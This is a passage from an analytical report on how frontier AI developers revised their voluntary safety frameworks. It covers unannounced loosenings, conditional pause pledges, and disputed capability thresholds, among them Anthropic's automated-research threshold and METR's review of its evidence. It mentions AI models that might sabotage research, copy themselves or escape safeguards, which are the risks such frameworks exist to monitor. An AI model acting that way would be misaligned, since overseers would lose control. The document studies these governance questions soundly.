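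A redline shows more of what changed than a changelog or version history does. Zhu traced one redlined revision in full, from RSP 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes, all visible in the redline. Someone who read only Anthropic's changelog and version history would have missed one of them and learned only vaguely of another. But a redline does not show which edits are material, and for two of the five changes, it did not make clear whether Anthropic had strengthened or weakened the commitment.

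Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The first draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on the Challenger space shuttle disaster. In a large organisation, each specialist sees only part of what is changing, so the people who write a changelog describe the themes they had in mind and miss many details. This would explain why changes often go unannounced, but not why loosenings go unannounced more often. The second explanation is that organisations show outsiders a reassuring formal structure that differs from what they do, and so talk more about what they add than about what they relax. Zhu thinks this better explains why loosenings are announced less, without claiming that anyone intended to mislead. The evidence for it is rather thin, because the difference depends on the boundary between announced and partially announced changes, where the coders disagreed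 most.

When a developer revises its framework without announcing the change, whatever the reason, it prevents the kind of dispute that could clarify a norm. Competitors, governments and employees cannot object to a change they have not noticed, so their lack of protest is not evidence that they accept it. Failing to announce the change also breaches the Seoul commitment on disclosure.

Zhu proposes legally requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Existing rules require less. California requires developers to justify material changes. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a changelog that states how and why the framework changed, but a company could satisfy that with a line such as Microsoft's. The rate of strict silence was 60% in the three revisions made before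 California's rule took effect in January 2026 and 67% in the five made after. The sample is too small to show that the rule failed, but there is no sign yet that it helped.

Anthropic already goes a little further than the law requires by including an itemised changelog, covering four versions, with its separate compliance document. However, the three earlier versions are no longer on the site hosting it, so readers cannot check the changelog against them. A duty to list changes would therefore also have to require developers to keep old versions available. Companies might still comply only in form, for example by publishing redlines full of trivial edits.

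### Two other assessments

Stelling and colleagues compared versions of two frameworks that changed during their study and also found commitments weakened without clear justification. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. xAI had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some circumstances, but later said only that it "may" do so.

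Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework listed the evidence the company would use to monitor a model after release, such as misuse incidents and continued testing. Version 3.0 mentions only "post-market monitoring". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", made several capability thresholds less precise, and allowed comparisons with competitors' models to influence deployment decisions. Each of these changes lowered the company's scores under the system used by Stelling and colleagues.

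These findings support Zhu's but are not fully independent of them, because Zhu used some of the same examples to calibrate the coding. They also cover only weakenings, whereas Zhu found that xAI's August revision loosened 17 commitments, strengthened 10 others and added 7.

A third assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), reached a much wider audience. In July 2026, the public-radio programme *Here & Now* cited it when reporting that leading AI companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols (WBUR, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, 2026). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the index, seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available up to 3 June 2026. The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind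 and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds.

The criticism became broader as people repeated it. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the panel said the changes at the four companies had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, but in the institute's detailed findings, that judgement comes from one reviewer and is only about Anthropic. Axios also noted that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several prominent panel members share its concerns. The panel nevertheless gave Anthropic's framework a B-minus, the highest mark of the nine, which shows that a company can weaken its commitments and still have stronger ones than its rivals.

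The word "quietly" is also misleading for some companies. Zhu's data track whether companies announced their changes, which the index does not measure. Anthropic announced the end of its unilateral pause, Meta recorded its new rule for high-risk models, and OpenAI listed the clause that lets it adjust safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. The word fits Google DeepMind better, since it did not fully announce any of the 23 loosenings in the two revisions Zhu traced.

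### Learning or erosion

None of this proves that developers have become less careful. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may learn that its original commitments were badly designed. It may also simplify its public text while strengthening its internal procedures. Developers wrote the first frameworks before they had much experience testing for dangerous capabilities, so one would expect them to discard some of their promises. A quarterly test, for example, is not much use if the important models arrive at irregular intervals.

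Learning alone is a less convincing explanation for why developers left changes unannounced, because a company that finds a better way to test its models has good reason to say so, as Anthropic did with its risk reports. Simplification could account for vaguer wording, but not for changing "will" to "may", which saves no space. But if developers were only backing away from their commitments, they would have had little reason to add 173 new ones, unless new laws or public pressure pushed them to. The evidence so far suggests that public commitments have weakened in many places, but it does not show whether developers' practices have weakened too.

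Comparing what developers promised with what they did before and after a revision would be the most direct way to find out. Companies publish a system card, a report on tests and safeguards, with most major models. xAI's weaker wording of August 2025 would look like caution about making promises if its later system cards showed outside red teams still testing its safeguards, and like a retreat if the tests had stopped. Zhu left system cards out of the corpus, so this comparison has yet to be made.

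The timing of a change could also help show why a developer made it. Stelling and colleagues consider an unexplained change particularly hard to interpret when it comes close to a high-stakes deployment decision. If a developer deletes a requirement shortly before finishing a model that would have failed it, the developer is probably responding to that model. It is more likely to be acting on what it learned from testing if it explains those lessons and makes the change when no such model is near completion.

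It would also help to know how burdensome the loosened commitments were. Learning should remove useless commitments regardless of their burden, whereas competitive pressure should mostly affect those that delay a release or require extra staff. Zhu has published the coding of all 710 commitments, so other researchers could count how many loosenings fall into each group. They would still need access to internal procedures to test the claim that a company does more in private than it promises in public. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it could not verify companies' claims and had to assume their official reports were truthful.

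## Commitments made conditional on what competitors do

Keeping a promise to hold back a dangerous model hurts a developer more if its rivals do not hold back. OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their frameworks with this in mind. OpenAI kept its requirements but may now lower them if a rival is careless. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause and now promises to delay only in particular competitive situations.

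### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires in an area of capability, such as cybersecurity, if another frontier developer builds or releases a system at the High or Critical threshold in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a system would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, and so limit what its own safeguards could achieve.

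OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has done this, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework, including Future of Life Institute president Max Tegmark, still objected to the clause.

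The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's may set a very low floor. If two careful companies adopt the same clause and a third releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, both could weaken their own safeguards nearly to the third's level. The condition about overall risk is the main protection, but it is hard for outsiders to check because a company can argue that its rival has already made the harm possible. Checking is even harder if the rival has not released its model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the change, mentions only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but the framework itself also covers a rival that has only developed one.

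Rivals can also affect how OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, because one factor it considers is the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework does not attach the clause's conditions to this step, so a careless rival could make a release look more acceptable without OpenAI invoking the clause.

### Anthropic's promise before 2026

Anthropic (2023) promised, in bold type on the second page of its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), to pause training if tests showed that a model was close to the next danger level and the matching security was not ready. The pause would last until the security was ready. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, it described the RSP as a set of protocols it was "unilaterally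 adopting".

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in one case, an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting governments. The example was a situation in which a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help defend against it.

In a footnote about ordinary competitors, Anthropic took the opposite position from its current one. It measured a model's danger against what people could already do without advanced AI, for example with search engines. It left other companies' language models out of that baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom". Anthropic wrote that if rivals' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

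Version 2.0, from October 2024, added a much broader exception, also in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that this made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. But the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and did not mention competitors.

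### What version 3.0 promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic says it will promote the industry-wide recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| What a model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
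|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its current protections or better ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Extend those protections to more uses and brief policymakers on the worst threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security against theft by states |
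| Sabotage important work in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, and on how it monitors them | Make a strong argument that the models will not do this |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, and test its models' behaviour and safeguards more thoroughly | Make a strong argument that neither states nor insiders could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself |

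Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet its own recommendations for known weapons and sabotage. It states no such expectation for the other two abilities, which could do the most damage, so the gap between its plan and its recommendations is widest there.

An appendix sets out two situations in which Anthropic would still delay a model. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

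The first is a clear lead. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

In the second scenario, the industry is careful. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors that have highly capable models, or will soon have them, can make a strong argument for safety, it will delay until it reduces risk at least as well as they do. Anthropic makes a weaker promise about individual safeguards. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

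Neither duty to delay covers a close race against a careless competitor, the case Anthropic gives as its reason for rewriting the policy. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy started with strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if rivals lagged behind, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards that Anthropic must raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. They add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the commitments it still makes unilaterally.

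### What Anthropic added

Anthropic replaced the general pause with two kinds of public document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and the company will grade itself against them. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal easier just because it cannot achieve it.

Risk Reports, due every three to six months, must cover all publicly deployed models and any used only inside the company that pose significant additional risks. Each report must assess the overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk rivals' models already pose.

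If Anthropic thinks the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other companies, its report must also compare the company's models and safeguards with those of its competitors, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive cannot approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

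Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge the report's conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements. Anthropic was already running pilot reviews before it was required to.

The next three versions made smaller changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from 2 April, clarified that the company may pause in situations the appendix does not cover, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic was always free to pause, so this is a statement of intent.

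Version 3.1 also redefined "highly capable", the term on which the duties to delay depend. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic says the earlier wording never meant doubling researchers' productivity, as some readers had thought. That would be easier to reach, because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress.

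According to Anthropic, version 3.2, from 29 April, lets the trust request outside reviews and approve who conducts them. This moves a little discretion away from management. Version 3.3, from 26 May, revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons and the rules for updating risk assessments between reports. Anthropic mentions no new duty to pause in its account of these versions.

### Why a lone pause might fail

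Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons why the old policy had become hard to keep. First, tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards alone. The think tank RAND, for example, had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security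 community.

A simple game shows when a pause by only one company would fail. Suppose companies A and B both have AI models with inadequate safeguards. Each cell below gives invented scores for how good the outcome is, first for A and then for B, taking both business and safety into account.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

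A and B each get one point more by continuing, whatever the other does. Both therefore continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If A pauses unconditionally, it gets 0, and B has no reason to join it.

A conditional promise can change the result. Suppose A will pause as long as B does, and resume as soon as it finds B continuing. If A can see what B is doing, B can no longer get 4, so it pauses and gets 3 rather than continuing and getting 1. Imperfect monitoring can be enough. If A has a probability *q* of catching B, then secretly continuing is worth *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 4, or 4 − 3*q*, to B. Pausing, which is worth 3, is at least as good once *q* reaches one third.

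But the same promise can also become an excuse. If two companies each promise to pause only once they have strong evidence that the other has paused, both keep their word even if neither pauses, and each can truthfully say that it is waiting for the other. For a pause to happen, one company has to go first, or the two must agree on a date and a way of checking.

Such a condition is harder to meet when it covers more competitors. If a developer will pause only when all four of its rivals do, and each rival is 80% likely to pause, independently of the others, the chance that all four will is only 41% (0.8⁴). Anthropic's appendix similarly requires strong evidence about all relevant competitors.

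Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie paper on if-then commitments and later led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, doubts that the prisoner's dilemma describes the industry. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky argues that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. In the model, this would mean B prefers racing to a joint pause. If B gets 2 when both continue and 1 when both pause, it will continue whatever A promises. Only something that changes B's payoffs, such as a law, could then produce a joint pause.

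### Would the world be less safe?

The table shows why a company might not want to pause alone. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that a lone pause could be worse for everyone. This holds only if Anthropic reduces the risk from other developers by more than its own model adds. For example, if its model adds two percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, its safety research and influence on policy would have to remove more than two points of risk from other developers. Anthropic names these benefits in the policy but does not estimate their size. The comparison must also include any pressure Anthropic's progress puts on rivals to move faster, which favours pausing.

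Karnofsky thinks a pause could make governments less concerned about the danger if the evidence is still ambiguous, though it might also alert them. Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky argues that if the company paused in such a situation, it would look alarmist and rivals could raise money and recruit staff more easily.

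This is a good reason not to pause at the first sign of danger, but it does not show that a pause would never help. Karnofsky agrees. He can imagine situations in which Anthropic should pause alone, but he doubts that anyone could specify them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

Developers can sometimes pause alone despite competition, as OpenAI has since shown. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company halted some of its work for two weeks, the first time it had paused parts of development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

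Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier company would unilaterally pause or slow down "by a significant amount", and OpenAI's two-week pause hardly refutes that. The old RSP might have required Anthropic to pause for far longer. Karnofsky thought that protecting models from state-backed hackers could mean pausing for years, and that Anthropic might need such protection within two years. A two-year pause might put a company out of business even if a two-week one would not, so OpenAI's pause is weak evidence about the one Anthropic was trying to avoid.

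### Did Anthropic break its word?

Anthropic did not violate the policy in force when it made the change. Every version allowed for revisions, and the company rewrote the policy before reaching the thresholds it feared would require a long pause. It explained the main change openly, although Zhu found that it left many smaller ones unannounced. The dispute is about whether people had good reason to think the promise was firmer than a policy the company could revise.

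In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, reports that Anthropic employees said on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Another commenter, aysja, writes that people made career decisions based on the promise to pause. Karnofsky replies that there is probably some truth in such claims but that few people have given specifics.

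Part of the argument is about an old exchange in which someone complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were very clear and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Hubinger now says he was describing what the text required, and that the text could always change. Habryka responds that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the condition whenever it likes.

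Some Anthropic staff accept part of the criticism. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Drake Thomas, an employee who says that the first RSP and many staff members made the commitments sound much more "ironclad" than they turned out to be. Thomas calls this poor judgement and admits to having done it too.

The texts support the critics more strongly for the first year than for later years. Version 1.0 contained a bold promise, an exception only for extreme emergencies, and a footnote ruling out rivals' models as an excuse. From October 2024, a careful reader could have found the broader exception, but it applied only if a rival had crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards or was about to. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can cross a threshold first without pausing, unless it has a clear lead with a highly capable model.

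Both Habryka and Mowshowitz think Anthropic was right to abandon a policy it would not have followed, but they object to the idea that breaking the promise therefore has no consequences. Mowshowitz argues that companies and governments will find it harder to trust Anthropic, and that other developers will be less willing to make sacrifices for safety. The payoff model supports the first point. A promise to pause if B pauses can influence B only if B believes it, and B has now seen A drop an earlier promise.

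Another problem is that Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a clear lead or whether its competitors are careful enough, and it warns in the appendix that it will often lack the information to be sure. Karnofsky defends the new policy partly by describing "an enormous amount of pressure" under the old one to conclude that models had not crossed a threshold, since concluding that they had could have forced a pause. The same pressure applies to the appendix. Anthropic has a strong incentive to find that a competitor is close behind, because it may have to delay a very valuable model if it concludes that it has a clear lead.

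Defenders mostly argue that the alternatives were worse. Williams and Freund consider two. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, losing its position at the frontier, or kept the promise and used the exception when the time came. The second option would have given the company a reason to understate how much risk its models added. They think it was better to admit the problem openly. They reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 at first, but came to value the Roadmap and Risk Reports, particularly because the reports cover models used only inside the company. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards.

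Karnofsky adds that achievable goals do more to change a company's behaviour than impossible ones. The old RSP pushed Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons, because that goal was difficult but possible. When staff turned to the next level of security, they had no realistic plan for reaching it. Karnofsky expects embarrassment and poor performance reviews to be enough to keep people working towards the Roadmap's goals, but acknowledges this is an open question.

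More disclosure helps with one weakness of conditional promises, because competitors can respond to restraint only if they can see it. But Anthropic's reports mostly cover its own conduct, so it cannot confirm that its rivals are being careful unless they publish something similar. Williams and Freund hope they will, but worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments and leave out the reports. They also think Anthropic is obliged, by its own argument, to campaign harder for regulation, and that it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's goals.

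### Application or validity?

Under the coding rule, OpenAI's clause counts as applicatory contestation because OpenAI accepts that a dangerous model needs adequate safeguards before release and disputes only how strong those safeguards must be after a rival has acted carelessly. The classification would change if OpenAI lowered its safeguards so far that the duty to have them no longer required anything.

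Anthropic's change is harder to classify because it concerns two duties. The company is contesting the validity of the duty to pause alone in a close race. The Seoul commitments make no exception for careless rivals, and Karnofsky says that unilateral commitments to pause were never a good idea. At least in form, Anthropic is contesting only the application of the broader duty to hold back a dangerous model, because it still names situations in which it would have to delay. If it had a clear lead, for example, it would have to delay even if it did so alone.

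The next question under the rule is whether those situations could realistically arise. A clear lead could arise, though Anthropic would be the judge of it. A careful industry depends on rivals. Anthropic attributes the rewrite of its policy to a "collective action problem", which implies that companies would hold back if they could rely on one another. But Karnofsky, the policy's chief architect, does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and does not consider better coordination a key goal of such policies.

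If the policy's account is right, the second condition could be met one day, and Anthropic would have good reason to specify which competitors count and what evidence would be enough. Anthropic specifies neither in the appendix. If Karnofsky is right, at least some competitors would refuse whatever Anthropic offered. Without regulation, the promise to match a careful industry would then have almost no practical effect, and Anthropic's remaining duty to delay would depend almost entirely on whether it judged itself to be well ahead.

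## Disputed thresholds and disputed compliance

A developer can weaken an if-then commitment without changing the promised safeguards, because it also controls the condition that triggers them. It can reword the threshold, accept weaker evidence that a model is below it, or decide that a particular model or danger falls outside the commitment. These moves all lead to disputes over application, which, according to norm contestation theory, should weaken a norm only if they become permanent.

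### Thresholds that lost their numbers

Several frameworks have a threshold for models that speed up AI research, because progress could then outpace developers' ability to test new models and make them safe. In February 2025, Google DeepMind set its threshold at any model that "can or has been used" to make AI progress substantially faster than in 2020 to 2024, and gave "2x" as an example. In September 2025, it changed the comparison to "historical rates" and no longer gave a number or a range of years.

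DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" the definitions of its thresholds. Zhu counts the change as a weakening. In the company's defence, the "2x" in the old wording was only an example, and nobody has a standard way to measure the speed of AI progress. But the example showed roughly how much acceleration DeepMind had in mind, and the dates in the old wording fixed the comparison. If AI progress ran at a speed of 1 until 2024, 1.5 in 2025 and 2 in 2026, the 2026 speed would be double that of the first period but only a third higher than in 2025. Under the new wording, DeepMind can choose either comparison.

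The new version also drops the word "can". Read literally, it covers a model only after someone has used it to accelerate AI development, whereas the old version covered any model capable of doing so. This change may matter more than the removal of the number, because safeguards are supposed to be ready before a dangerous ability causes harm.

xAI dropped a number too. In December 2025, its criterion for deploying a model was that it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. In June 2026, the company replaced this with unspecified "risk acceptance criteria" that include a margin of security. The old limit was very lenient, but anyone who ran the test could check it.

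DeepMind's vague announcement is fairly typical. Zhu found 60 material changes to triggers and thresholds in revisions that came with some explanation. Developers left only 18% of these changes out of their explanations, but they mentioned another 42% without making clear what had changed or in which direction.

### Attackers and models left out

Anthropic applies its ASL-3 standard, a set of stronger safeguards, to models that might help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The standard includes protection against theft of a model's weights. Until May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded from the threats it covered were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. It activated ASL-3 the same month.

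Anthropic called this a minor revision and published a redline. It argued that the danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets past the safeguards) than through theft. Few employees could steal a model, so in Anthropic's view they hardly affect the overall risk.

A less favourable reading, given the timing, is that Anthropic lowered the standard to one it could meet just before it had to comply. The small number of employees capable of stealing the weights is also only partly reassuring, because a single employee who put them online would give everyone a model without safeguards. But Anthropic did give its reasons, and insider theft could still be much less likely than a jailbreak. The public texts don't show whether the company would have met the older standard.

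Anthropic still treats insiders as a potential danger. It recommends that all developers of models that automate research show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use a model to cause a catastrophe. However, it no longer promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

In a footnote to its April 2025 framework, OpenAI says that if a model is below the High threshold, versions of it that OpenAI has distilled, fine-tuned or quantised will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. Distilling (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) and quantising (compressing a model) are unlikely to make a model more dangerous. The exemption is harder to justify for fine-tuning, which is further training and can teach a model new skills. According to Zhu, OpenAI's twelve-item changelog does not mention the footnote.

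### Changing the test after missing it

In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of its failures to follow the first RSP to the letter. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had omitted basic methods for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the tests were not designed to show that a model could be scaled up sixfold before reaching the threshold. Anthropic judged that these failures had created little risk.

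Admitting to such small failures suggests that Anthropic took its commitments seriously, but the company also changed the rules it had failed to follow. Version 2.0 extended the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led staff to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing, and that nobody yet knew how to calculate a precise margin.

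Version 2.0 also ended the use of tests specified in advance. Instead, Anthropic would make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Such a case can cover dangers that a fixed test would miss. However, Anthropic both writes the case and decides whether it is good enough, so it can avoid an unwanted result more easily than it could with a fixed test.

Anthropic also changed one of its thresholds. Under the first RSP, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would automatically have needed stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 made this ability a "checkpoint" that leads only to more testing, because Anthropic no longer thought it dangerous enough at that level to require ASL-3 safeguards.

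### Anthropic's AI research threshold

The most persistent dispute is over when Anthropic's models will have automated AI research. The table lists changes to this threshold and some of the company's rulings on it.

| Date | Change or ruling |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Version 2.0 adds a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Version 2.1 splits it into fully automating entry-level research and dramatically accelerating progress |
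| 10 February 2026 | Anthropic rules that Claude Opus 4.6 is below the entry-level threshold |
| 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 has one threshold, for automating or dramatically speeding up the work of top research teams |
| 2 April 2026 | Version 3.1 defines this as replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, or doubling the pace of AI progress |
| 8 July 2026 | Version 3.4 clarifies that the doubling must appear in the overall pace of progress |
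| August 2026 | Anthropic rules that its models are still below the threshold, but with less confidence |

If Opus 4.6 had crossed the entry-level threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out and that the decision required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised when it launched the previous model, and so did much of what the threshold would have required.

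Two weeks later, Anthropic had dropped the entry-level threshold. It still used the entry-level question as evidence, reasoning that a model unable to replace a junior researcher could not replace a whole team.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined that evidence. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests, so they could no longer show how capable it was. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about how likely it was that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

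The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 employees had chosen it, the survey would have done little to show that the risk was very low, because they might have meant 1% or 49%. METR also thought the wording might have nudged people towards low answers. The survey opened with a statement to staff that it was one of the main inputs to the decision on the threshold, and the heading of the key table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

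Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with people who gave the lowest answer, so it could correct mistakes in only one direction. One of the five never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) treated this as a significant flaw in how the company presented its evidence.

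METR also objected that progress could accelerate enormously without full automation. For example, a model might run every experiment and analyse the results while humans only chose the direction of research.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR also expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey.

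This is probably the best example so far of a dispute over application having the effect theory predicts. Both sides accepted the threshold, an outsider saw some of the unpublished evidence, and the argument exposed an error and led to suggestions for a better survey. The arrangement still depended on Anthropic's goodwill, because the company could have vetoed publication of the review, though it requested no redactions.

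### Doubling compared with what?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4) gives an example of doubling the pace of progress. Suppose computing power normally triples each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). The threshold requires that the company observe or expect a doubling compared with its fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

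The July revision addressed a question raised in discussion, whether AI crosses the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown in research. Suppose easy improvements are running out, so that progress without AI tools would fall to half its old pace, and AI tools bring it back up. AI would then be doubling the speed of research, but the overall pace would not have changed. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, which is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. Research in this situation may well continue at a steady pace.

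The decision makes sense for that purpose, but it leaves the threshold less useful as an early warning, because AI could take over more and more of the research without the overall pace revealing it. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The requirement about causes is also hard for outsiders to check. According to hugobowne's notes on Claude Mythos Preview in *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an index of model capabilities had begun to rise 1.86 to 4.3 times as steeply as before, a range mostly above a doubling. Anthropic attributed the change to human research and ruled that the model had not crossed the threshold, though it was less confident in this ruling than in those for earlier models. The ruling may have been right, but it depended on what caused the progress, and only Anthropic has most of the relevant evidence.

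By August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products, according to the brokerage Webull's summary of that month's Risk Report. The company thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast, though it had become less sure of this because its most concrete tests had stopped showing improvements. A LessWrong post, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, points out that the report shows capability growth accelerating but still short of the required doubling.

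In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, any frontier developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. This is a fairly charitable view of their judgement, but it means the threshold has little effect on what they do. He wants developers to honour thresholds even when they think a case should not count.

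Anthropic also uses this threshold's wording to define the "highly capable" models to which its remaining duties to delay apply, so each revision changes when those duties begin. Zhu's records show that 16 days after the July revision, Anthropic updated its separate compliance document, which closely follows California's law, to match the new wording. A company can thus change what the state can hold it to by editing its voluntary policy.

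### A weapons threshold revised before a close call

The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons changed in a similar way. In version 3.0, it covered models that could help expert teams make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed it to cover models that could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. It also lowered the minimum severity to that of events comparable to COVID-19. The first change makes the threshold harder to reach, and the second makes it easier.

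Two weeks later, Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5. The company concluded that the model was below the new threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

That sounds close to the older description, but the model would not necessarily have crossed the older threshold, which required deadlier weapons. Anthropic said it changed the wording to better track the danger. Still, when a company rewrites a threshold two weeks before such a close decision, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the new definition is better or just convenient. Anthropic could have helped by publishing its decision under both wordings.

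### OpenAI's designation of Astra

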